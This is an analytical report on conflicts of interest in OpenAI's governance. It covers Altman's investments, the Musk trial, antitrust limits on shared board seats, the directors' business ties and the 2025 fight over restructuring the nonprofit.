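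Exposure can begin to affect a company before publication, because the company learns of an investigation when reporters start asking questions. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal asked about talks between OpenAI and Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which Altman's family office holds shares. Altman had proposed that OpenAI buy the company or take a controlling stake. After the Journal's questions, people close to OpenAI said the talks were no longer active.

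This is the best evidence that a reporter's question stopped a conflicted deal, but it is weak. Altman had just declared a "code red" and told staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. The Journal also found that OpenAI and Stoke kept discussing a rocket-launch agreement in 2026. At most, the question may have helped end an acquisition plan that OpenAI already had a good business reason to drop.

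When OpenAI set up a Slack channel to discuss the Helion investment, some employees stayed out of it because they worried that their messages might end up in court, Mint reported. Their fear was reasonable, since Musk had been suing OpenAI since 2024, and it gave people with doubts about a deal a reason not to write them down. If staff became equally guarded about a model's risks, the prospect of exposure could make OpenAI's safety decisions worse, though there is no evidence that this has happened.

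Neither Altman nor Helion's backers clearly pulled back after the article came out. Altman left the board but kept his stake, which was worth considerably more after the publicity than before. 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a sensational Chinese account of later American reporting, put its value at $4.1 billion. Helion's funding round grew to $500 million in September (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*). The following month, *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* (Stenlund, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the US Commerce Department planned to invest $175 million.

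### The Musk trial

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In his lawsuit, he accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose and enriching themselves. He asked the court to remove Altman and award $150 billion in damages, which would go to charitable work. The three-week trial, which opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, revealed more about OpenAI's conflicts of interest than the company had published in the previous two and a half years.

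On May 12 Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman held stakes. The stakes were worth more than $2 billion in total at the end of 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms*. They included his stake in Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which is developing anti-ageing drugs. Altman's stake in the chip maker Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million, although Cerebras had a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI. His Helion stake was worth about 500 times as much, so ranking the companies by contract size would have overstated the Cerebras conflict relative to the Helion one.

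#### What recusal covered

Altman testified that he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. When asked what this involved, he said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported. He also testified that he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion in late 2022 and had vouched for it as a good deal. He said he was recused "on both sides" for the agreement the companies signed in 2024, and that he did not sign it.

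Under this definition, Altman could suggest a deal with his own company, argue for it and then step aside while others approved it. The people left to decide would know what their chief executive wanted. Recusal of this kind is much weaker than staying out of the matter, and helps explain how he could propose a $500 million investment in Helion while describing himself as recused.

Altman helped negotiate OpenAI's $200 million data deal with Reddit while he held a stake in Reddit that had been worth more than $600 million when the company listed in 2024. He testified that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about the matter, that other people were in the room and that the board would approve any final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". Most people would not call it recusal to negotiate one side of a deal while owning part of the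 other. But if his account is right, the board knew about the conflict and accepted it, so telling the directors more would not have changed anything.

Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, defended Altman in court as "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his other companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. Taylor joined the board only after Altman's dismissal, so he and Toner, who also gave evidence, could both be right if Altman became more open after nearly losing his job. That would be a benefit of the 2023 dispute. But Taylor also had reasons to defend a chief executive his board had endorsed, and his claims are difficult to check without the audit committee's records.

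#### Brockman's stakes

Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. His better-known ties to Altman's companies are worth far less. His holdings in Cerebras, Helion and the computing company CoreWeave total less than $5 million, according to Ámbito's *¿Quién es el cofundador de OpenAI que debutó en la lista Forbes* (2026), though he also has $471 million in Stripe.

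Brockman's $30 billion stake in OpenAI matters most for safety. He oversees both the company's computing infrastructure and its product business, and he gains directly if its products succeed. This conflict of interest is closer to a structural one than a hidden personal one, since startup founders usually own shares in their companies. The size of his stake was news, but OpenAI could not remove the conflict by asking him to sit out a vote, because nearly everything he works on affects the value of his shares.

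#### The verdict

Musk lost on May 18, when the jury found after two hours of deliberation that he had missed the three-year deadline for filing his claims. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" because there was enough evidence for the jury's finding, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

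The jury therefore did not decide whether Altman had acted improperly, and the case neither validated OpenAI's conflict rules nor proved self-dealing. If Musk had won, the court could have imposed serious penalties on OpenAI and might have removed Altman. The lawsuit forced executives to produce documents and answer questions under oath, but everyone kept their jobs and no new safeguards were required. It also produced Zico Kolter's testimony about delayed models, which bears more directly on safety than any of the testimony about Helion.

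### What Congress and the states asked for

On May 8, during the trial, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman to request a briefing from an officer familiar with the audit committee, all documents about that committee since 2015 and every version of OpenAI's conflict policies. He set a deadline of May 22. The Oversight Committee said it was investigating whether executives use nonprofits' money to inflate the value of startups in which they hold an interest, and that the results would inform possible legislation.

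These requests were sensible, because an outsider would need the policy and the audit committee's records to judge whether the 2024 reforms had any force. But as of early December 2026, the committee conducting the inquiry does not appear to have published any documents or findings from it. OpenAI may have answered privately, in which case the committee learned something that employees, investors and the public did not.

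Four days after Comer's letter, ten Republican state attorneys general wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), asking it to examine OpenAI's filings closely before the company sold shares to the public. They argued that state pension funds would probably become "forced buyers" because the funds hold pooled investments that would include OpenAI once it was listed. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reported that the attorneys general wanted conflicts of interest and executives' transactions on the public record. The SEC declined to comment.

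The SEC has more power than a congressional committee over a company that wants to list its shares, because the SEC must clear the company's filing. OpenAI had filed preliminary paperwork for a listing by June 9, according to AP (2026). *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) notes that the filing was confidential. The public therefore couldn't read its account of related-party transactions, but some figures leaked. According to 新智元, 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter went to related parties. These include Microsoft, an investor and major supplier, so the percentage is weak evidence about Altman's own companies.

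In September Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026. He told Fortune's editor that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, connected the remark to the alarm that followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned publicly that AI companies were moving recklessly. The delay also postponed the public prospectus in which OpenAI would have to describe its dealings with Altman's companies. Investors still did not have that document seven months after the attorneys general wrote.

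### Rivals, partisans and the facts

OpenAI had good grounds to question its critics' motives. Musk owned a direct competitor and wanted Altman removed from his job. OpenAI said that commercial motives drove Musk's suit and called it part of "an ongoing pattern of harassment", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*. Comer had supported Musk's work on the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. No Democratic attorney general signed the letter to the SEC.

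None of this makes the main facts unreliable. Altman testified under oath, with lawyers on both sides ready to catch mistakes, and confirmed the size of his Helion stake, his early advocacy for a deal and his narrow idea of recusal. Brockman gave the estimate of his own fortune. Musk, as a hostile litigant, was probably better at extracting these details than a neutral one would have been, because he could afford a three-week trial and had a strong incentive to look for embarrassing material.

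Comer wrote that the 2023 board had asked Altman to step down because it knew so little about his investments. The Journal article he cited said only that potential conflicts contributed to the dismissal, and WilmerHale described a broader breakdown of trust. The attorneys general accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing", although no court had found that he improperly enriched himself at OpenAI's expense. Comer and the attorneys general both relied on the Journal's reporting in their letters, so the letters don't independently confirm it.

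The critics' motives had a larger effect on which questions they asked. Comer asked about inflated valuations, the attorneys general about pensions, and Musk mainly about whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission for profit. Neither Comer nor the attorneys general asked in their letters whether Altman's investments had influenced how OpenAI tested a model or when it released one. Even if OpenAI had met every request, the likely result would have been better financial disclosure.

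### Whether any safety decision changed

There is no public evidence that the exposure of Altman's investments changed a safety decision. OpenAI became more cautious in the second half of 2026, but its caution has other explanations. Its August slowdown in training followed the Hugging Face break-in. Infobae's *Patriminio neto de Sam Altman en septiembre de 2026* (2026) reports that in September Altman responded to a proposal from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, by agreeing that companies should moderate the pace of frontier development and promising outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. OpenAI's pause on models was already in effect in October, when twenty House Democrats asked the company to maintain it until independent oversight existed and asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity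 incidents’*.

The trial and the investigations may have weakened Altman's position and made him readier to accept limits. The Journal reported in April that some shareholders had begun to ask privately whether he should lead OpenAI through a stock-market listing, and had suggested Taylor as a successor. That pressure might well have made him want to look responsible, but it could also have pushed him to reassure shareholders with faster growth. The security incidents are enough on their own to explain the new caution.

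Altman's testimony at the trial slightly supports the idea that his Helion stake could make him keener on rapid expansion. He said that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes into securing energy and computing power, and Helion hopes to sell energy to data centres. Yet OpenAI slowed its training in August while he still held the stake, so the stake did not prevent the slowdown. This is only weak evidence that the conflict is harmless, because Helion does not expect to deliver electricity to Microsoft, its first big customer, until 2028, and a short slowdown in training would hardly affect Helion's value.

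The attorneys general complained that, because Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly, his interests have "only limited alignment" with the company's financial performance. An ordinary listed company would deal with this by restricting his outside investments and paying him in stock, which would protect shareholders from another Helion proposal. But this could worsen a different conflict of interest, because Altman makes the final decision on whether a model is safe to release and would then have a large personal stake in releasing it, as Brockman already has.

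## Board seats tied to investors, customers and rivals

OpenAI could decide how strictly to police Altman's investments, but US antitrust law limits who can sit on its board by forbidding some shared directorships outright. In 2023 and 2024, a director who had co-founded a rival startup left OpenAI's board, Microsoft gave up its place in the boardroom, and Apple reportedly dropped a plan to take one. Critics have since turned to directors whose companies buy from OpenAI, ties that antitrust law mostly doesn't cover.

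### When the law forbids a shared director

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 law now in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, bans a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies. Companies count as competitors if an agreement between them to stop competing would break antitrust law. An officer is someone the board elects or chooses, such as a chief executive. The law firm BCLP notes that the ban can apply to companies that compete in only one product line. The ban is meant to stop rivals from sharing sensitive information or coordinating their plans through a shared director or officer.

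The FTC adjusts the law's size threshold each year, and for 2026 both companies must have more than $54,402,000 in capital, surplus and undivided profits. Above that size, the law still allows a shared director if the companies' competing sales, meaning revenue from products that compete with the other company's, are small by any one of these measures:

- Either company has competing sales below $5,440,200 a year (the 2026 figure).
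- Either company's competing sales are below 2% of its total sales.
- Each company's competing sales are below 4% of its total sales.

The 2% exception is generous to very large companies. Microsoft's revenue was about $245 billion in the year to June 2024, so it could have shared a director with OpenAI until its competing products brought in about $4.9 billion. Directors who were eligible when they took the job can also stay for a year if a later change in the companies' circumstances makes them ineligible.

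When the FTC believes someone is breaking the rule, it issues a complaint and sets a hearing at least 30 days later. After the hearing, it can order the company to remove the director. Competition Policy International's *Antitrust Chronicle* (2023) described the American agencies' new approach to Section 8 as aggressive and noted that the European Union has no equivalent ban.

Section 8 mentions only directors and officers. A board observer attends meetings but cannot vote, so on a literal reading a rival's employee could sit in as an observer and hear much of what the directors hear. In a January 2025 filing in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the FTC and the Justice Department argued that companies can't use observers to get around Section 8. The filing was not a ruling, but it made observer seats riskier for competitors.

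### Reid Hoffman's departure

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had been an OpenAI director for several years when he co-founded Inflection AI in March 2022. Inflection set out to build its own chatbot. Hoffman also sat on Microsoft's board and was a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm. He left OpenAI's board in March 2023, saying he wanted to avoid conflicts because he and Greylock were investing in companies that might use OpenAI's technology.

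Section 8 probably did not require him to leave. Inflection released its chatbot, Pi, two months after he left, so it can't have had many competing sales. The 2% exception probably allowed his Microsoft seat too. He may still have been wary, because the Justice Department had announced the previous October that seven directors had resigned from five companies' boards after it raised concerns about Section 8.

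Neither regulators nor the press had paid much attention to Hoffman's position before he resigned, so public scrutiny explains little of his exit. Musk attacked Hoffman's board seats at OpenAI and Microsoft in a revised complaint in November 2024, 20 months after he resigned.

Hoffman's resignation may have affected control of OpenAI more than its conflicts of interest. Two other directors also left in 2023, and OpenAI had not replaced any of the three by November. Four of the six remaining directors dismissed Altman, but four votes would not have been a majority on a board of nine.

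### The observer seats of Microsoft and Apple

Shortly after Altman's return, Efrati, Lessin and Holmes reported in *OpenAI Isn't Expected to Offer Microsoft, Other Investors a Board Seat* that the new board did not plan to include outside investors. They took this as a sign that safety practices would come ahead of investors' interests. On November 29, 2023, OpenAI announced a compromise that would give Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board.

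On December 8, 2023, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority asked for comments on whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Alphabet, Amazon and Anthropic to provide information about their AI deals. In June, news outlets reported that the FTC would lead an antitrust investigation of Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in early July, saying that the new board had made good progress and that the observer role was no longer needed.

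Apple never formally took its observer seat on OpenAI's board. It announced in June 2024 that it would build ChatGPT into its devices, and on July 2 Bloomberg reported that Phil Schiller, the head of its App Store, would become an observer later that year. About a week later, as Microsoft gave up its own observer seat, the Financial Times reported that Apple would not take one either. OpenAI said it would hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead.

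Antitrust scrutiny probably explains much of Microsoft's decision to give up its seat. The company had faced seven months of inquiries, and it could learn most of what it needed to know about OpenAI through their contracts. Merger control was probably a bigger worry than Section 8, because the seat would have helped a regulator argue that Microsoft influenced OpenAI's decisions. Microsoft's own explanation is also plausible. It had wanted to observe the board after Altman's surprise dismissal, and by July the new directors had been in place for months. Three weeks after giving up the seat, Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report, which would have made keeping the seat harder to defend.

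The timing is more suggestive in Apple's case. Its reported plan to take an observer seat on OpenAI's board fell through within days of Microsoft giving up its own seat, while the ChatGPT deal went ahead. Apple had never confirmed the plan, so it may have been less settled than it looked.

### Investors without a seat

Fan and Nguyen explain that startup investors normally insist on board seats because the investment is risky, and that those seats give them a say in hiring and firing executives and in whether to sell the company. Anthropic's two largest corporate backers have no seats on its board. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google held roughly 14% of Anthropic in June 2026, with a contract limiting it to 15%. The stake was worth about $135 billion at Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion.

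Amazon doesn't disclose what percentage of Anthropic it owns, but estimates put it in the mid-to-high teens. An April filing valued its holding at $74.2 billion, based on a much lower valuation of Anthropic from February. Of that, $32 billion was non-voting preferred stock and the rest was convertible notes, debt that can turn into shares.

Section 8 does not cover these shareholdings, because it only restricts people who hold two offices. Google's Gemini competes directly with Anthropic's Claude, so a Google executive on Anthropic's board would be an obvious target for the FTC, a problem Google avoids by staying off the board.

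An investor may not lose much influence by going without a board seat. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic, with $30 billion of that dependent on milestones. If the milestones concern growth, they could put more pressure on Anthropic's release schedule than one director could. Anthropic has also promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services in the next decade, and Amazon sells Claude to its own cloud customers. Directors owe legal duties to the company and speak in meetings that are minuted, whereas an investor's call to the chief executive may leave no record.

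Microsoft had neither a voting seat nor an observer seat on OpenAI's board when it offered jobs to Altman and his staff in November 2023. By making that offer, it did more than most directors to decide who ran the company. Nothing it is known to have done later as an observer had a comparable effect.

### The OpenAI Files

On June 18, 2025, two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a website documenting concerns about OpenAI's restructuring, leadership, safety practices and conflicts of interest. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, had spent about a year collecting public information on the company. The site was more than 50 pages long, according to Field's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*.

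The watchdogs drew on corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters, social media posts and press reports. The Tech Oversight Project's press release *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) counted more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. Nolan (2025) pointed out in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that journalists had already published much of the material. The site made scattered facts easier to find and compare but added few new ones.

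Johnston told Field that it was "an archival project" and that readers should draw their own conclusions. But in the press release, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which partnered with him, accused Altman of lying to directors and self-dealing. The watchdogs said they had received no money or help from Musk, Anthropic or any other competitor of OpenAI, but they were not neutral, since they were campaigning against the restructuring.

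The site made two main claims about OpenAI's directors, according to a copy of its summary on the forum chachara.club. The first was that OpenAI treated directors as independent if they owned no OpenAI shares, while apparently overlooking their investments in companies that benefited from OpenAI partnerships. The second was that OpenAI had announced no recusals from the decision on whether to restructure and remove the limits on investors' profits.

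The first criticism is sound, because a director who owns no OpenAI shares can still profit from the company's success or from the price it charges a particular customer. The second is weaker than it seems, because companies rarely announce recusals and a director could have stepped aside privately. Asking for recusal was still practical, since Delaware's protection for conflicted deals requires only two disinterested directors and OpenAI's board had more than two members without an obvious business tie.

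OpenAI declined to comment to Field and did not respond to Nolan, so there was no detailed rebuttal. The restructuring went ahead in October. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the attorneys general of California and Delaware acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence when they approved it. However, many other people had raised the same concerns. The site's clearest influence was on other campaigners. Not For Private Gain later cited it as documentation of directors' business ties.

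### The directors' other businesses

By September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted six of the OpenAI Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One was Altman. The other five were:

| Director | Outside business | Connection to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra | Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Quora's Poe service is a major customer |
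| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Chief executive of Global Infrastructure Partners | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund |
| David Vélez | Chief executive of the digital bank Nubank | Nubank is a customer |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | BNY is a customer |

Not all of these ties give a director a reason to rush a model out. Ogunlesi has the most straightforward interest in fast growth, because data centres are worth more if developers keep training larger models. A bank may want better models soon, but it has a lot to lose if those models help criminals break into banks.

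D'Angelo's history shows that directors who are also customers don't always defer to management. He was already running Quora when he voted with other directors to dismiss Altman in 2023. Quora's Poe also competes with ChatGPT for users, so his business could bias him against OpenAI's management as easily as in its favour.

Taylor's position raises a question under Section 8 because he is a director of OpenAI and an officer of Sierra, and the two companies may compete. Fan and Nguyen report that the employees who threatened to quit in 2023 asked for him by name as an independent director. He launched Sierra a few months later. Sierra sells customer-service agents to businesses, and OpenAI sells businesses tools for building their own. Even if a regulator decided that the companies competed, the arrangement would be legal if OpenAI earned less than 2% of its revenue from products that compete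 with Sierra's, but outsiders don't have that figure. No regulator has publicly challenged his dual role.

#### Two customers join the board

OpenAI announced the appointments of Vélez and Vince on July 21, 2026, the same day it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The OpenAI Foundation praised their experience of technological change and "disciplined governance" but did not mention the conflict of interest created by their companies being OpenAI customers. OpenAI's website does profile both companies' use of its products.

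According to NeoFeed, OpenAI wanted executives who had led large listed companies because it was preparing to go public. Vince is well qualified on those grounds, having spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, where his jobs included chief risk officer. BNY's spending on OpenAI's products is presumably trivial compared with its other costs.

Vince was to chair the board's audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. This makes the tie more awkward, because it would put a customer in charge of reviewing everyone else's business ties, including Altman's.

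These appointments raised the number of directors with ties of the kind Not For Private Gain lists from four of eight to six of ten. OpenAI made them after more than a year of criticism over its directors' businesses. The agreements with the attorneys general left the board to decide whether such ties compromise a director's independence. Publicity may have deterred other candidates, but it did not stop OpenAI from appointing customers.

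#### Zico Kolter and Gray Swan

Zico Kolter is not among the six OpenAI directors listed in *Not For Private Gain*, although his outside business is more closely related to safety than any of theirs. He co-founded Gray Swan, a startup that tests and secures AI systems. OpenAI disclosed that he was Gray Swan's chief technical adviser when he joined the board in August 2024. He still held that role in 2025 while chairing OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, according to Datadog's *Zico Kolter*, a conference biography.

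Gray Swan's customers are likely to be the companies whose models it tests. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a model it released in January 2025, includes results from Gray Swan's testing platform. Kolter could therefore have a financial reason to favour more outside testing, which might make OpenAI safer, or to prefer Gray Swan's tests to better ones. He might also hesitate to anger a potential customer by delaying its model's release. There is no public evidence that any of this has influenced him.

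Another co-founder of Gray Swan, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, gave up his stake in the company in July 2024, after critics pointed out that he was promoting a California bill that might have increased demand for its services. This removed the grounds for that criticism, and he continued to support the bill.

### Expertise and recusal

Kolter's defenders can point out that his expertise and his business come from the same research. The Bradford Era (2024) reported that in 2023 he and the team behind Gray Swan got ChatGPT to produce insults and bomb recipes despite its safeguards. "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing," he told the newspaper. Someone who has broken a company's safeguards is well placed to judge whether it has repaired them, and people with that skill tend to have offers from industry. A director with no ties to AI might not know which questions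 to ask.

The same defence is weaker for the bank executives. Running a company that buys from OpenAI may teach a director what businesses need from a model, but it does little to prepare them to decide whether the model could escape a test environment. OpenAI also did not need executives from two customers to get experience of running a listed company, though it might have struggled to find large companies that bought nothing from it.

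Recusal can handle many of these conflicts. Vince can leave the room when the board discusses BNY's contract, and Kolter can stay out of any decision to hire Gray Swan. Recusal works badly for decisions about whether to release a model, because a release affects every customer and supplier, and most of the board would have to leave. Kolter's committee would also lose its chair whenever Gray Swan's results were part of the evidence.

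Paul Christiano's appointment to the board and the safety committee suggests that expertise and independence are not entirely at odds. The lawyer Tyler Whitmer, one of the critics behind Not For Private Gain, had earlier asked OpenAI for more independent directors who understood AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. Christiano founded a nonprofit research organisation and has spent recent years in government. He is not a complete outsider, because he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. The OpenAI Foundation did not say whether he still holds any shares from that time.

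### Whether removing a tie affected safety

Hoffman's resignation is very unlikely to have affected OpenAI's next major release, GPT-4. The company had finished training the model the previous August and launched it less than two weeks after he resigned. A successor might have judged later models differently, but OpenAI did not appoint one before the board collapsed in November.

Microsoft's observer on OpenAI's board had no vote, so the observer's departure couldn't have changed the result of any vote. Directors may have spoken more freely about risks without their largest investor in the room, but there is no public evidence that they did, or that OpenAI tested any model for longer as a result. Microsoft kept its stake and its contracts, and gave up an arrangement that regulators could have used against it. Reduced antitrust risk is the only benefit that anyone outside the two companies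 can identify.

Section 8 exists to protect competition, and in some circumstances that aim could conflict with safety. AI companies that wanted to slow down together would need to coordinate somehow, and a shared director is one way for rivals to do that. A regulator enforcing Section 8 has no reason to ask whether the companies were discussing prices or precautions, though they could coordinate in safer ways than by sharing a director.

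The removal that came closest to affecting a safety decision was Altman's from OpenAI's safety committee. In 2024 he announced that he would lead the new committee, but a few months later the company replaced it with one made up of Kolter, D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the former Sony executive Nicole Seligman. According to Fortune (2024), his removal seemed intended to address possible conflicts of interest. It took the chief executive, who answers for OpenAI's growth, out of the group that reviews its models. The new committee later delayed some of those models, though Altman might have agreed to the same delays.

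## The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring and the conditions it produced

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, unlike antitrust officials, have a reason to ask whether OpenAI is careful with its models, because a charity controls OpenAI and the charity's stated purpose is to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. When OpenAI proposed in 2024 to end the charity's control, its critics could appeal to both attorneys general, who had the power to sue the company. The dispute ended in October 2025 with written conditions, several of them about safety.

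### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, and its certificate of incorporation "irrevocably dedicated" its property to charitable purposes. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped investors' profits and kept full control of the business. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". In principle, the nonprofit could cancel a profitable model because it was dangerous, and investors had agreed to accept the loss.

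On December 27, 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that it planned to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would have owned shares in the PBC and pursued charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science, but it would have had no more say over a model's release than any other minority shareholder.

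OpenAI's board complained that the existing structure did not let it "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The company needed far more money than it had expected, and investors who could provide that much wanted ordinary shares. OpenAI's critics thought the whole purpose of the structure was to keep investors' interests out of the board's decisions.

OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a restructuring. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* put the amount OpenAI might have had to repay without a restructuring at $26.6 billion. OpenAI's directors were therefore deciding whether to give investors more power while investors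 could make refusal very expensive.

### Opponents who wanted different things

The consumer group Public Citizen had been writing to the attorneys general since Altman's dismissal in 2023. It described OpenAI's nonprofit as little more than a rubber stamp and wanted the state to dissolve it and give its assets to other charities. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* reported that Meta also urged Bonta to stop the conversion. Musk was already suing OpenAI, and both he and Meta had a commercial interest in weakening it.

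On April 9, 2025, a coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits and labour groups sent Bonta the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They asked him to sue OpenAI, halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the charity's assets and transfer them to an independent nonprofit. California had done something similar in the 1990s, when the health insurer Blue Cross of California gave two foundations more than $3 billion in stock after moving assets into a for-profit subsidiary. Fred Blackwell, who runs the San Francisco Foundation, told Politico that the petition was about keeping OpenAI's charitable assets for the public and "isn't about trying to stop the conversion", according to the foundation's *News Round-Up*.

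The open letter Not For Private Gain (2025), published later that month, argued mainly that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control of a leading AI company. It compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. The signatories included ten former OpenAI employees and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, along with Luigi Zingales, who had studied press coverage of Russian companies.

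The most important disagreement was over OpenAI's reply that it could do little to make powerful AI safe if richer companies overtook it. If OpenAI would handle such systems more carefully than its rivals, raising money could serve safety even while somewhat weakening its governance. The campaigners answered that nonprofit control was the main reason to expect OpenAI to be more careful, and that the plan would remove it. They also cited reports that the company had rushed its safety tests and broken a promise to give its safety researchers 20% of its computing power. Their answer is strong against a plan that ended nonprofit control, but weaker against one that only replaced the profit caps with ordinary shares.

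The opponents of the restructuring had aims that would have affected safety very differently. If Public Citizen had won everything it wanted, the public would have gained a rich charity with no control over OpenAI's models. Not For Private Gain called for the nonprofit to keep that control.

Its signatories also asked which directors were taking part in the decision, what conflicts of interest they had and whether any of them would receive shares. OpenAI later announced that the board had approved the final terms unanimously, but that doesn't show whether any director recused themselves.

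### Why charity law gave two officials a lever

A charity has no shareholders, and the people it is supposed to help usually can't sue its directors. State law gives much of the job of holding directors accountable to the attorney general. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, treats its attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, including those of charities incorporated elsewhere. Public Citizen pointed out that the California office can also ask a court to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purpose.

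Charity law also restricts what directors may agree to. Not For Private Gain relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case in which the court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. The campaigners read the case to mean that a deal that clearly threatens the charity's purpose isn't binding even if disinterested directors approve it, so recusal alone would not have saved the December plan.

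Neither attorney general sued, so no court tested that argument against the plan. OpenAI's lawyers denied that the company had misused charitable assets and, while the two sides were cooperating, set aside the question of how far Bonta's authority extended. But investors were waiting for the restructuring, and a lawsuit could have delayed it for months. The threat of one therefore probably put pressure on OpenAI, even if the state might have lost.

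Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, applied for relator status, which would have let them sue on California's behalf. The state refused in April 2025, and OpenAI informed the court in Musk's own case through a *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). According to Tong, in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, Bonta's office thought that Musk had not shown that the public would benefit and that he appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. Two months earlier, he had led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit, a conflict of interest that lost him the state as a potential ally.

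### The partial reversal of May 2025

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The business would still become a PBC and would no longer cap investors' profits. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, wrote that OpenAI had made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice later attributed the decision to "engagement and prompting" by Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings.

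The officials' reviews began before the petition and open letter of April 2025. Jennings began hers on October 9, 2024, in response to news of the plan, and disclosed it in a court brief that Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported in January. Bonta's office wrote to OpenAI on December 6, asking how it intended to transfer assets out of the nonprofit. In Delaware, then, publicity did lead an official with the power to intervene to open a review, but the news was about a corporate plan rather than a director's hidden interest.

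Musk may also have contributed to the reversal in a way he did not intend, since a board worried about his bid had its own reason to keep the nonprofit in control. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover.

Under the new plan, the nonprofit would still have much less power, because it would control the PBC's board rather than manage the business directly. In a second letter on May 12, Not For Private Gain (2025) explained that the PBC's directors would by default have to balance the mission against shareholders' returns, even if the nonprofit had chosen every director. The attorneys general would also lose power, because their authority over the business came entirely from the nonprofit's, as Tong (2025) reported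 in *Group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring raises concerns about new revamp plan*.

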